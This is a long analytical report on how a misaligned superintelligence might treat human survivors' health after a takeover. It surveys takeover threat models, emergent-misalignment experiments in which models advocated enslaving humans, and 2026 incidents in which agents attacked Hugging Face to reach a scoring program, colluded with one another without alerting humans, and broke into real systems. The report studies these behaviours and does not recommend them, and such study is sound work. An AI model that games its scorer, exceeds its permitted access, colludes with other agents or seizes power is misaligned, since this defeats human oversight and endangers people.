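Yudkowsky argues that people won't necessarily be given something just because it would take little of the giver's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. He also couldn't grant every request of that size, since his money would run out after a little over two billion of them.

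Several readers think Arnault was a poor example for Yudkowsky to choose. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is less than 0.1% of his fortune but far more than $77. One reader thinks Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another points out that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a random wish. Nesov adds that humanity as a whole is much more noticeable than any one person or group asking for help.

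These replies all depend on the AI having some goodwill towards people. Yudkowsky says he was making the narrower point that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted it.

The replies are also weaker for medicine than for sunlight. Survivors already have the Sun, but nobody has a cure for ageing, so they would be asking the AI to give them something new. This would take very little power. If the Sun's output were Arnault's fortune, 10 kilowatts for everyone would be about three cents, and a 10-gigawatt research programme would be less than a thousandth of a cent. But an AI with no interest in human health would not give up even that much power.

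An AI that cares only a little about people could still let them die early on. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI willing to pay $1 for your survival. While it is dismantling the planet, oxygen and food are no longer free, and a place in a space habitat costs far more than $1. If you had survived, the same AI might gladly have paid for your medicine a century later.

### What exactly would the AI care about?

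An AI that cared enough to act would do very different things depending on what it cared about. Writers on AI risk describe several possibilities, mostly in arguments about whether humans would survive. The medical consequences below are inferences from their descriptions.

Suppose the AI wants as many of today's people as possible to stay alive. It would have a strong reason to cure fatal diseases and an even stronger one to treat ageing, which eventually kills nearly everyone who survives them. It would have much less reason to treat deafness or arthritis. Once ageing was cured, accidents would cause most deaths, so the AI might also forbid people to drive, swim or leave home.

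An AI with a rule against killing people might still give them no medicine, since the rule needn't forbid letting them die. Under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt doesn't count it as killing if an AI lets everyone live a normal human lifespan without granting immortality.

An AI that cared only about the species could do almost as little. It would need to provide only enough medicine to keep births level with deaths, and it might prefer not to treat ageing, because people who didn't grow old would fill their allotment sooner. In replies to readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes a more extreme possibility, in which a stingy superintelligence lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data. AIs pretending to be humans would serve as the first society, and the superintelligence would use internet archives to restore the culture.

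Nesov accepts that this would kill everyone now alive. His essay is about "the future of humanity", by which he means all the minds and developments that originate in present civilisation, and he says it might eventually contain few or no biological humans. His argument for a high quality of life therefore applies to whoever the AI decides to keep, which need not include anyone alive today.

Concern for people's own wishes would probably lead to the best medicine. Patients could ask for a cure, refuse it or stop halfway, and anyone who wanted to live for centuries could try. The AI would still have to decide which wishes counted, such as when a child refuses an injection or an addict asks for a drug. Soares asks whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby age. Keeping someone six months old for ever would be a terrible use of life extension, but the AI would need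 some idea of what the baby would want later to see why.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists more ways an AI could misread people's wishes. The AI might grant any wish that fitted within an energy budget, including a wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, even if people later outgrew those values. A treatment that most people in the 2020s found distasteful could then stay forbidden for thousands of years.

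A reader of Soares's post thinks that training on human culture is likely to make an AI respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those that already existed. It would probably leave hospitals running and let people do their own research unless the research looked dangerous, but it would have no particular reason to give them a cure.

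If the AI valued happiness as measured by some instrument, it might treat pain and depression first, because they lower the reading. But drugs or electrodes could raise the reading faster than good health would. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay worry that such an AI would lock people in a "pleasuredome", or that it would value a particular computation in the human brain and fill the universe with chips that imitate it, which would need no medical care.

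An AI that wanted human approval might provide excellent medical care, since few things earn more gratitude than saving someone's life. But it could also rewire people's brains to approve of whatever it did, which would take less work than curing them.

| What the AI values | Fatal disease | Ageing | Pain and disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person staying alive | Cures it | Treats it | Ignores most of it unless it shortens life |
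| Not killing anyone | Lets it run its course | Lets it run its course | Does nothing |
| The species continuing | Controls it enough to keep up numbers | Probably does nothing | Treats what reduces births |
| People's own wishes | Cures it on request | Treats it on request | Treats it on request |
| Leaving people alone | Lets people treat it themselves | Lets people work on it themselves | Lets people treat it themselves |
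| Measured happiness | Treats it if it lowers the reading | Unclear | Suppresses it, perhaps with drugs |
| Human approval | Cures it, or alters patients | Treats it, or alters patients | Treats it, or alters patients |

An AI has a dependable reason to treat ageing in people alive today only if it cares about each person's life or wishes. Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but the estimate doesn't separate this kind of concern from other motives. It also includes cases where outsiders pay the AI to keep people alive, and those outsiders might have either kind of motive.

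Wealth is slightly different, because an AI that left people alone might let them build an economy. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubts they would keep their wealth. Dogs with property rights couldn't tell a fair deal from a fraudulent one, and people trading with a superintelligence might likewise quickly lose everything they owned. The reader suggests the AI could give them a basic income so that their mistakes weren't permanent, but it would again have to care how they fared.

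### Soares's argument that the motive would be distorted

A real AI would probably have many preferences that affect one another. This was the main reply Soares, posting as So8res, gave to Greenblatt's suggestion that an AI might care a little about humans. He argued that any weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be what best satisfied those preferences. Even if they were, he doubted that the result would be good.

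Yudkowsky and Soares explain in If Anyone Builds It how this could happen. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had complete control over it they would probably change it. Some insect larvae tunnel through the flesh of living animals, and a very powerful conservationist might at least insist on an anaesthetic. The result would be a compromise between preserving nature and reducing suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would likewise want to change them, perhaps to make them quieter or need less food. It could do this with the same techniques it used to cure disease, so the altered humans might be in excellent health.

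This is why Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that a slightly humane AI would provide a slightly nice future. An AI that held all human values at a low weight might give people a small but good life once it had satisfied its larger aims. They expect an AI to have something more like a few humanlike drives with important parts missing. According to the essay *Niceness is unnatural*, human niceness has many particular details, and a very different mind would probably fill them in so differently that people wouldn't recognise the result as nice.

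Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you're doing, you try something else. An AI can notice that people would rather not die without having a perfect theory of human welfare. Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Life extension could easily go this way. A woman might accept one treatment to keep her brain young, another to improve her memory, and a third to dull her grief. After 300 years, she might have little in common with the woman who accepted the first. It isn't obvious that anything would have gone wrong, since people also change a great deal between 10 and 60. The danger is greater if the AI chooses which treatments to offer and has its own ideas about what she should become.

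During the exchange, Soares came somewhat closer to thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. His argument is more persuasive about some motives than others. An AI that wants there to be happy humans can make happier ones than those it already has. But if it wants existing people to get what they ask for, it would fail at its own goal by replacing them or remodelling them against their will. Experiments on current models could partly answer which of these motives, if either, training would produce.

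### When treatment changes the mind

Greenblatt counts altering a person without their informed consent as death if the change seems to them about as bad as dying or makes them someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brains to make them highly approve of the AI.

Under this definition, a person in perfect health can count as dead. If an AI cured all disease, stopped ageing and made everyone adore it, Greenblatt would count billions of deaths, even though a doctor would find those people fit and with centuries ahead of them. Anyone estimating how long people would live after a takeover has to choose whether to count such people as dead.

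In medicine, it is hard to separate healing people from changing them, because treating the brain can do both. A drug for severe depression may alter what someone wants from life, and many patients are grateful for it. Making an 85-year-old brain young again might alter more. Asking for consent may not settle which changes are acceptable, because the AI would control the alternatives. If it offered people a choice between dying of old age and living on with a more agreeable personality, many would probably accept the new personality, and it is unclear how free that choice would be.

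Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to do such things to people. Training might give it odd preferences about humans, who feature heavily in the training data, but he expects that on reflection it would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. That makes brain rewiring less of a worry, but the same reflection could also remove a wish to look after those people, and with it a reason to give them medicine.

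### When a longer life is worse

Medicine can also prolong a bad life. One reader complains in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that people who expect AIs to keep humans alive seldom mention the risk of fates worse than death. Captivity now ends at death, so a prisoner aged 40 might endure another 40 years. If the AI had defeated ageing, the prisoner might endure 1,400 years by Bostrom's figure, which is 35 times as long, and an AI that also prevented accidents could extend this further.

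This wouldn't require any cruelty on the AI's part. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so makes people repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this, because developers who could get that close could almost surely have stopped the AI until they got its values right. They also imagine an AI that puts digitised people in a simulated world and doesn't intervene. The first few to master that world become its dictators until the stars die out, and nobody can outlive them.

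None of these writers estimates how likely such lives are. Greenblatt says an AI might mistreat people to carry out a threat, possibly on behalf of some other power, but he thinks this is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares offer their examples as illustrations and expect that an AI would never care about people in any of these ways.

Survivors would be much safer if they could refuse treatment. An AI that cared about their wishes would let them stop treatment, and some people would probably choose to die after 200 years, or at 80. But one that cared only about keeping each person alive would have as much reason to prevent suicide as to cure cancer.

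## Do present AI models show any care for people that could outlast misalignment?

Developers may build a superintelligence from language models, which researchers can already examine for signs of what it might care about. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people nurse their sick, mourn their dead and mostly take it for granted that a cure is a good thing. They then train it further to be helpful and avoid harm. An AI that turned out misaligned might still keep some of what it learned. If a flaw in its training taught it to value winning above honesty, for example, it could still prefer healthy people to sick ones. A superintelligence would need so few of its resources to provide good medicine that even a weak preference might be enough to make it do so.

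An AI that takes over is by definition one whose training failed, so the polite answers of a well-behaved chatbot are a poor guide to it, and models that are already misaligned are a better one.

### The argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless, but he doesn't find this reassuring. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that an AI able to invent new sciences must have a way to find the rare actions that work, and he knows of only two. One is imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. Because most people aren't ruthless, an AI that imitates them isn't either. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the AI has a goal for the future and searches for whatever actions would achieve it.

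Byrnes thinks this kind of search turns modest goals into extreme ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make happiness as likely as possible, which might mean drugging people by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". By the same logic, an AI that learned it was bad for patients to die might come to care only that no deaths appeared in the records.

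He believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans have written. So he thinks people will either invent a different kind of AI or change language models until they rely on consequentialism, and he expects ruthlessness by default in both cases. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for thousands of years and asks whether they would develop a new civilisation's worth of science. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks they could judge them only by results, so the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries.

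A reader, presenting the optimists' case, replied that humans in the box would pursue goals too, and their social instincts would stop them from being ruthless. An AI that imitated people well enough might acquire those instincts along with the skills. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate how that person learns. The reader's own view is that developers would probably make such AIs ruthless by accident.

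Byrnes's argument is most persuasive for an AI that never learned from human writing. If developers start with a language model and then reward it for results, the rewards might erode its concern for people or leave much of it intact. Byrnes gives reasons to expect erosion, but no measurements of how fast it would happen.

### How models value human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. From these choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often a model prefers it. To compare human lives, they varied how many lives were at stake and fitted a curve:

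U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each group of people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in effect traded ten American lives for one Japanese life, since the two had roughly the same utility. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If asked directly, it may deny valuing one country's people over another's.

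A superintelligence with these values would care about people, but it would favor some nationalities over others when providing medical care. If treatments were scarce in the first years after a takeover, Americans could wait much longer for them than Japanese people. The bias would matter less once there was enough for everyone.

The shape of the curve is more worrying, because under a logarithm, going from one life to a thousand adds as much utility as going from a million to a billion. The experiment comes nowhere near showing that the curve holds for the whole of humanity, but if it did, keeping eight million people alive would provide about 70% of the utility gained by going from one person to eight billion. An AI with such values might look after a few million people very well and make much less effort for everyone else.

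Mazeika and colleagues also measured impatience, which could make an AI unwilling to delay its expansion for people's sake. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. An AI that discounted this way and expected most of its rewards millions of years ahead would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, unlike one with a constant yearly discount rate.

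A later experiment found that such values depend heavily on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, sometimes with no other task and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices covered 50 outcomes, including preventing a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions, and curing Alzheimer's disease.

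The models ranked outcomes in nearly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, and they generally preferred saving lives to receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Preferences about human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

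Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a safety result from one context gives little assurance about another. But the exact exchange rate may not matter much for survivors, because any level of concern within a range spanning a factor of about 60 million would keep people healthy but powerless. Even the most variable exchange rates in the experiment shifted by a factor of hundreds at most for the great majority of outcomes. The danger is that concern would disappear or turn into hostility. None of these writing tasks put a model in charge of anyone.

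### Models that turned hostile

Researchers have turned models hostile with surprisingly little training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

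Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. One question was what the model would do as ruler of the world. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeated this kind of training on other models, includes a reply in which the model defends its plan as "the fastest way to ensure a unified world without conflict or dissent". According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the original experiments also produced models that expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world.

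The model didn't become hostile when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the hostility. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the code makes the difference, and that a model trained to deceive programmers learns to be malicious in general. They report that other teams got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and that these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

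A model that learned to write bad code also became willing to hurt people, which weakens the hope that a flaw in one part of an AI's training would leave its concern for health intact. *Alignment Pretraining* tested four models that had learned from different mixtures of text, one of which included extra material about well-behaved AI. All four still became misaligned after the harmful training.

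*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is more reassuring about how common the effect is. It tested 12 open models and found consistent hostility in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models mastered the programming task before they turned hostile, so developers could prevent much of the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues had doubted that such a simple fix would work. Neither paper offers much comfort about superintelligence, since both found that larger or more capable models were more susceptible.

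If a superintelligence kept this hostility, survivors could expect captivity or worse. It would not need slave labour, so it would have no practical reason to keep its captives healthy, though it might extend their lives to prolong their punishment. But the models in these experiments were far from consistently hostile. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the questions even after the harmful training, and Betley and colleagues describe its hostility as diffuse rather than directed at a goal.

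### What the agents wanted in 2026

In those experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on harmful examples. The models in the 2026 incidents had no such training, so their behaviour is better evidence of what unintended misalignment might look like.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines the agents' private reasoning. Many of the agents had a security exercise that was impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for another way to pass. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons that 100 of the agents gave for joining the attack, and an agent could have several reasons.

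| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' past attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| To do a job that another agent had assigned, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
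| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% acted mainly to find solutions or past attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI they used tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

None of the listed reasons is a wish to hurt people, but concern for people rarely held the agents back. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to join, another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

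The agents were much more considerate towards one another. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain this. The pattern is still worrying alongside GPT-4o's preference for some AIs over some humans, because a superintelligence could be generous to other AIs but not to people.

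If a superintelligence cared only about its score, it would probably take over the scoring program and give itself the highest score. People's health would matter to it only if it affected the score. An AI scored on the number of patients it cured could falsify the records, or keep making people ill so that it could cure them again. If the score had nothing to do with people, the AI would have no reason to treat them, even if it had some reason to spare them. It might also see them as a threat, since they could try to change the score.

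In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

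During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and took only 1% of the evidence as a sign that the systems were real. When researchers later showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies took 79% of it that way, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Claude model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on.

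These models seem to have had some concern about harming real people, but they often put the task first. An AI that wanted human survivors to be healthy could do the same. If deaths rose in a distant shelter and investigating would interrupt work it considered more important, the AI might decide that the figures were wrong or that the patients were already dying, and so let them die without ever having to choose to.

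Byrnes would expect this kind of narrow pursuit from AIs that developers reward for results. However, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the reward training made models less likely to twist evidence. This is some evidence that developers can reward results without removing all of the models' restraint. But the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real system.

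### From a test to total power

In the experiments on human lives, models stated their preferences, but their answers had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tried to avoid this weakness by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. It found that the models shared many preferences, some of which their training objectives didn't easily explain. But choosing which question to answer is very different from choosing whether to build a hospital. The paper also cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take.

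Models' stated values have some connection with their choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The connection is loose enough that models could still often make unexpected choices when lives are at stake.

Even developers struggle to tell what a model believes. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation. Two months later, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. Anthropic had the full record of each incident, and the longest runs lasted only about a day and a half. Predicting how a much more capable AI would treat people over centuries is far harder.

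No test can give a model total power. Today's models operate among people who can retrain them or shut them down, and some of their apparent concern for people may depend on that. Before a takeover, genuine concern could look identical to concern that is only a way of passing tests. The latter would disappear after a takeover, because a superintelligence would no longer have that reason to please anyone. If its concern were genuine, it might then have the resources to cure everybody.

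An AI's values could also change as it thought about them or built its successors. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. If that trend continued, an AI that cared slightly about people would try to preserve that concern, as Nesov's argument requires. But it would try just as hard to preserve a preference for Japanese lives over American ones. It also might not know how to pass its values on, even if it wanted to.

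In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that the first AIs able to do research without human help might recognise this danger. They could refuse to build a superintelligence until they knew how to make it share their values, perhaps delaying it for decades. A reader thinks this is unlikely, because an AI might have no attachment to its current values and might welcome those of a smarter successor. The experiment on larger models gives Nesov some support, but it measured only stated preferences. If the reader is right, survivors could end up depending on an AI that no human had trained, built by an earlier AI that was indifferent to whether its successor cared about people.

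## Could survivors, or anyone else, pay for their medicine?

An AI that was indifferent to people might still supply medicine if somebody paid for it, just as a pharmacist can sell insulin without caring about the customer. The buyers could be the survivors themselves, paying with their property or labor, or someone far from Earth who wants humans to be alive.

### What people could offer

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs whose goals differ from people's would usually do better by trading with them than by attacking them. War destroys things that both sides want, and an attempt to take over could fail or be discovered early. AIs could also become far richer than people by selling their work, so they would gain little by robbing them. Once human labour has lost most of its value, Barnett expects people to live much like pensioners, on income from shares, land and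 public benefits. They could use that income to buy a cancer drug from an AI, much as patients now buy one from a drug company.

For this to work, AIs would have to respect human property even when they needed nothing from its owners. Barnett thinks they would do so to protect their own property. If a government seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would fear losing theirs when they got older. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have the same worry.

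His colleague Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the law to allow it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. The First World War and the Russian Civil War also contributed to the collapse.

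The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could protect the property of everyone who does useful work and deny that protection to everyone else. Assadi answers that an old AI living on its savings would then be in the same danger as people, so any AI that expects to become obsolete should oppose such a rule. But AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades that wouldn't work on human brains. The Russian example doesn't answer Filan either, because the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and taking property from people who produce nothing wouldn't reduce production in the same way.

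Even if their property were secure, many people couldn't afford much. By this report's rough estimate, the world's private wealth is about $500 trillion, or $60,000 per person, but the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of it, or $2,500 each. Almost nobody could afford a treatment that cost $400,000, like today's CAR-T therapy. The price would matter much less if AIs sold the formula for a drug, because one government or charity could buy it and let every factory make the drug, unless the contract forbade that.

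### Giving AIs the right to trade

Today an AI can't legally sell anything, because it is a company's property. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett expects that some AIs will try to escape human control and others will ask for legal freedoms, such as owning property and making contracts. People would probably take either as a sign of misalignment and tighten their controls.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and misaligned AIs could end up at war. They say a company has every reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals only partly match its own, and the AI has every reason to resist. Each side does best by striking first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to exterminate each other wouldn't help, because a side that was wiped out couldn't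 sue the other for breaking it.

One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. People and AIs could then make billions of small deals. A person might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and together they would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

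In their model, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets 5,000 points, and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. An honest trade earns each side only 3 points, but they can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 rounds each has more than it could have won by attacking. Peace is still fragile, because a side that expects an attack does better if it attacks too.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but more rounds aren't always enough. If an AI values later rewards less, even endless trade is worth only a limited amount to it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, weekly rounds would be worth about 5,300 points, slightly more than an attack, but monthly rounds would be worth only about 1,200. The points are illustrative, but an impatient enough AI would attack under any payoffs that made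 victory attractive.

Trade also requires people to have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work after AIs surpassed them at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, so it could use all its computing power for its main goal. In return, it could give them vaccine formulas, which would take it little effort to produce.

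The argument fails if the AI is short of something its workers also need. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would seize the power stations and let people starve. If growing one person's food under lamps took 10 kilowatts, the AI would save energy by replacing that person with a repair robot that ran on one kilowatt.

### Could the AIs simply leave people out?

Critics of Barnett point out that AIs able to take over together could share the world with people or shut them out and divide everything among themselves, which would leave each AI with more. One critic says Barnett is in effect betting that superintelligences couldn't solve this coordination problem, which doesn't look very hard compared with the other things they could do.

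Barnett replies that AIs wouldn't obviously all unite against humans. Smarter models take more computing power to run, so he expects many future AIs to be only as clever as their jobs require. Some might be no more capable than a person, and they would have reason to fear a rule that let the strong rob the weak. His critic thinks superintelligences would learn to align these lesser AIs with themselves, so that a large population acted as one. The critic adds that superintelligences might eventually understand their own society well enough to be sure that robbing people wouldn't endanger anyone else.

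Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly surpasses everyone, or if AIs become so good at cooperating that they no longer need property rights. He doubts that they will cooperate perfectly. If two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their agreements, for instance, one of them might hide a back door in it. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at only 5–10%, mainly because the AIs would have to use existing chips and produce all their own data during it. Without an explosion, he expects AIs to join the human economy gradually and get used to its property rights, because their skills are so uneven. The models of early 2026 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still struggled to book flights, though this is weak evidence about what superintelligences could do.

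People might be safer if they owned very little. The AIs would gain a great deal by shutting people out if people held half the world's wealth, but almost nothing if people held a billionth of it. In a large enough economy, a billionth could still buy excellent medicine.

### How far ahead is the AI?

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three levels of power. People could control low-power AIs indefinitely without giving them any rights. These AIs would not take over, and people could use them for medical work, as they do today.

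Moderate-power AIs could escape human control, but a war would still be risky and destructive for them. Here people have something to bargain with. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of everything. The AI can expect to end up with p(1 − d), so it should accept any deal that offers it more. The most that people can keep is therefore

1 − p(1 − d)

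In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of all resources. The AI expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so people could keep up to 60% in a peace deal. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, people could keep at most about 2%. If the AI's chance of losing and the share of resources destroyed were each one in a million, people could keep at most about two millionths.

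Whether people's share of the economy would pay for their medicine depends on how much the economy has grown. The world spends about 10% of its output on health. A 2% share of today's economy would cover a fifth of that, but if AIs made the economy 100 times larger, 2% would cover it 20 times over. If people held only two millionths, the economy would have to grow 50,000-fold to cover even today's care.

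A high-power AI could defeat humans at almost no risk and would gain nothing from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein say of such an AI that "We are dead either way", whether or not it has rights. They leave aside the possibility that it cares slightly about people. But if it did spare people, the survivors would have nothing to buy medicine with, since they would own things only because the AI allowed it.

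So trade works best where there has been no takeover. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines takeover to exclude cases where AIs gain power through deals they largely keep. If people granted AIs rights and grew rich by trading with them, we would have reason to expect fewer takeovers, but we would learn little about how survivors of a takeover would live.

Trade before a takeover could still help survivors. A moderate-power AI might sell people cures for ten years, use the proceeds to become a high-power AI, and then take over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger. If the AI then left people alone, they could still make any drug whose formula they had bought, provided they kept the factories. And if many AIs shared power after a takeover, they might honour the property rights humans already had in order to protect their own, which is the reason Assadi gives.

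### What would an outside payer want?

Greenblatt thinks other powerful beings might pay an AI to keep people alive. He guessed that about 60% of his case rests on this, and the rest on the AI's own concern for people. In his Redwood Research notes, he lists several kinds of payer but doesn't discuss what each would be buying, which is the main question for medicine. The following table gives three possibilities, with inferred medical consequences.

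| What the payer wants | What the AI must deliver | Medicine for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | A living population, perhaps a small one | Enough to keep up the numbers |
| Human flourishing | People whose lives go well | Cures, and treatment for ageing if people want it |
| Records of humans | Brain scans or genetic data in storage | None |

A payer who wants people to flourish would clearly buy them medicine, but other payers might not. One reader of Greenblatt's notes suggests that anyone willing to pay extra to keep people living, when storing them would take so few resources, probably also cares about their standard of living. That is plausible if the payer sympathizes with people, but a payer who wanted a living population to study might not mind if its members died at 80.

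### Aliens the AI meets later

The simplest deal is a sale. As the AI spreads through space, it might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens have built. Some of them might value humans and offer energy, matter or technology in exchange. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to preserve something to sell, even if it didn't care about humans itself.

But the sale might be millions or billions of years away. To deliver the people alive today in their own bodies, the AI would have to stop their ageing and keep them safe until then. It could deliver a living species by letting people have children, or deliver brain scans by storing them. A buyer who didn't insist on the original people would give the AI no reason to treat their ageing.

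The buyer would also see only what the AI offered on the day of the sale. If people had died of untreated cancer in the first century after the takeover, the AI could hide this or sell healthy copies made from their scans. It would have a reason to treat today's patients only if it expected buyers to care how it had treated people in the past and to be able to find out.

Soares considers this outcome "somewhat specific and narrow". He accepts that an AI might sell backups of people, but expects that most ways of doing so would involve a step most people would call death. An AI might sell several copies of the same person, and the aliens might distort a mind before restoring it. Greenblatt replies that running uploads takes so few resources that an AI with any reason to run them probably would. People would then have some kind of life after the sale, but perhaps very long after their bodies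 had died.

In a comment on the Redwood Research notes, the reader who doubted that AIs would care about people also doubts that aliens would care in the right way. The reader argues that, for this to happen, a fair share of aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, and not feel that a trillion happy beings elsewhere made up for it.

### Deals between parties who never communicate

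Two parties could also make a deal without meeting, which writers call acausal trade because neither side's action causes the other's. Slate Star Codex explains it with two people in separate rooms who each have a perfect model of the other's brain. Each can propose a deal in thought, use the model to check whether the other would accept, and then do their part. Neither has to trust the other, because both already know what the other will do.

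The version that might save people relies on an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which history keeps splitting into branches. In some branches people lose control to an AI, and in others they build an aligned one and become immensely rich. The survivors might want to help people in the branches that went wrong. They can't send anything there, but they can work out what kinds of AI took over and what those AIs want. If one wanted paperclips, the survivors could make paperclips in their own branch, but only if it was the kind of AI that would spare people in return. The AI would predict this and spare its humans so that more paperclips existed overall.

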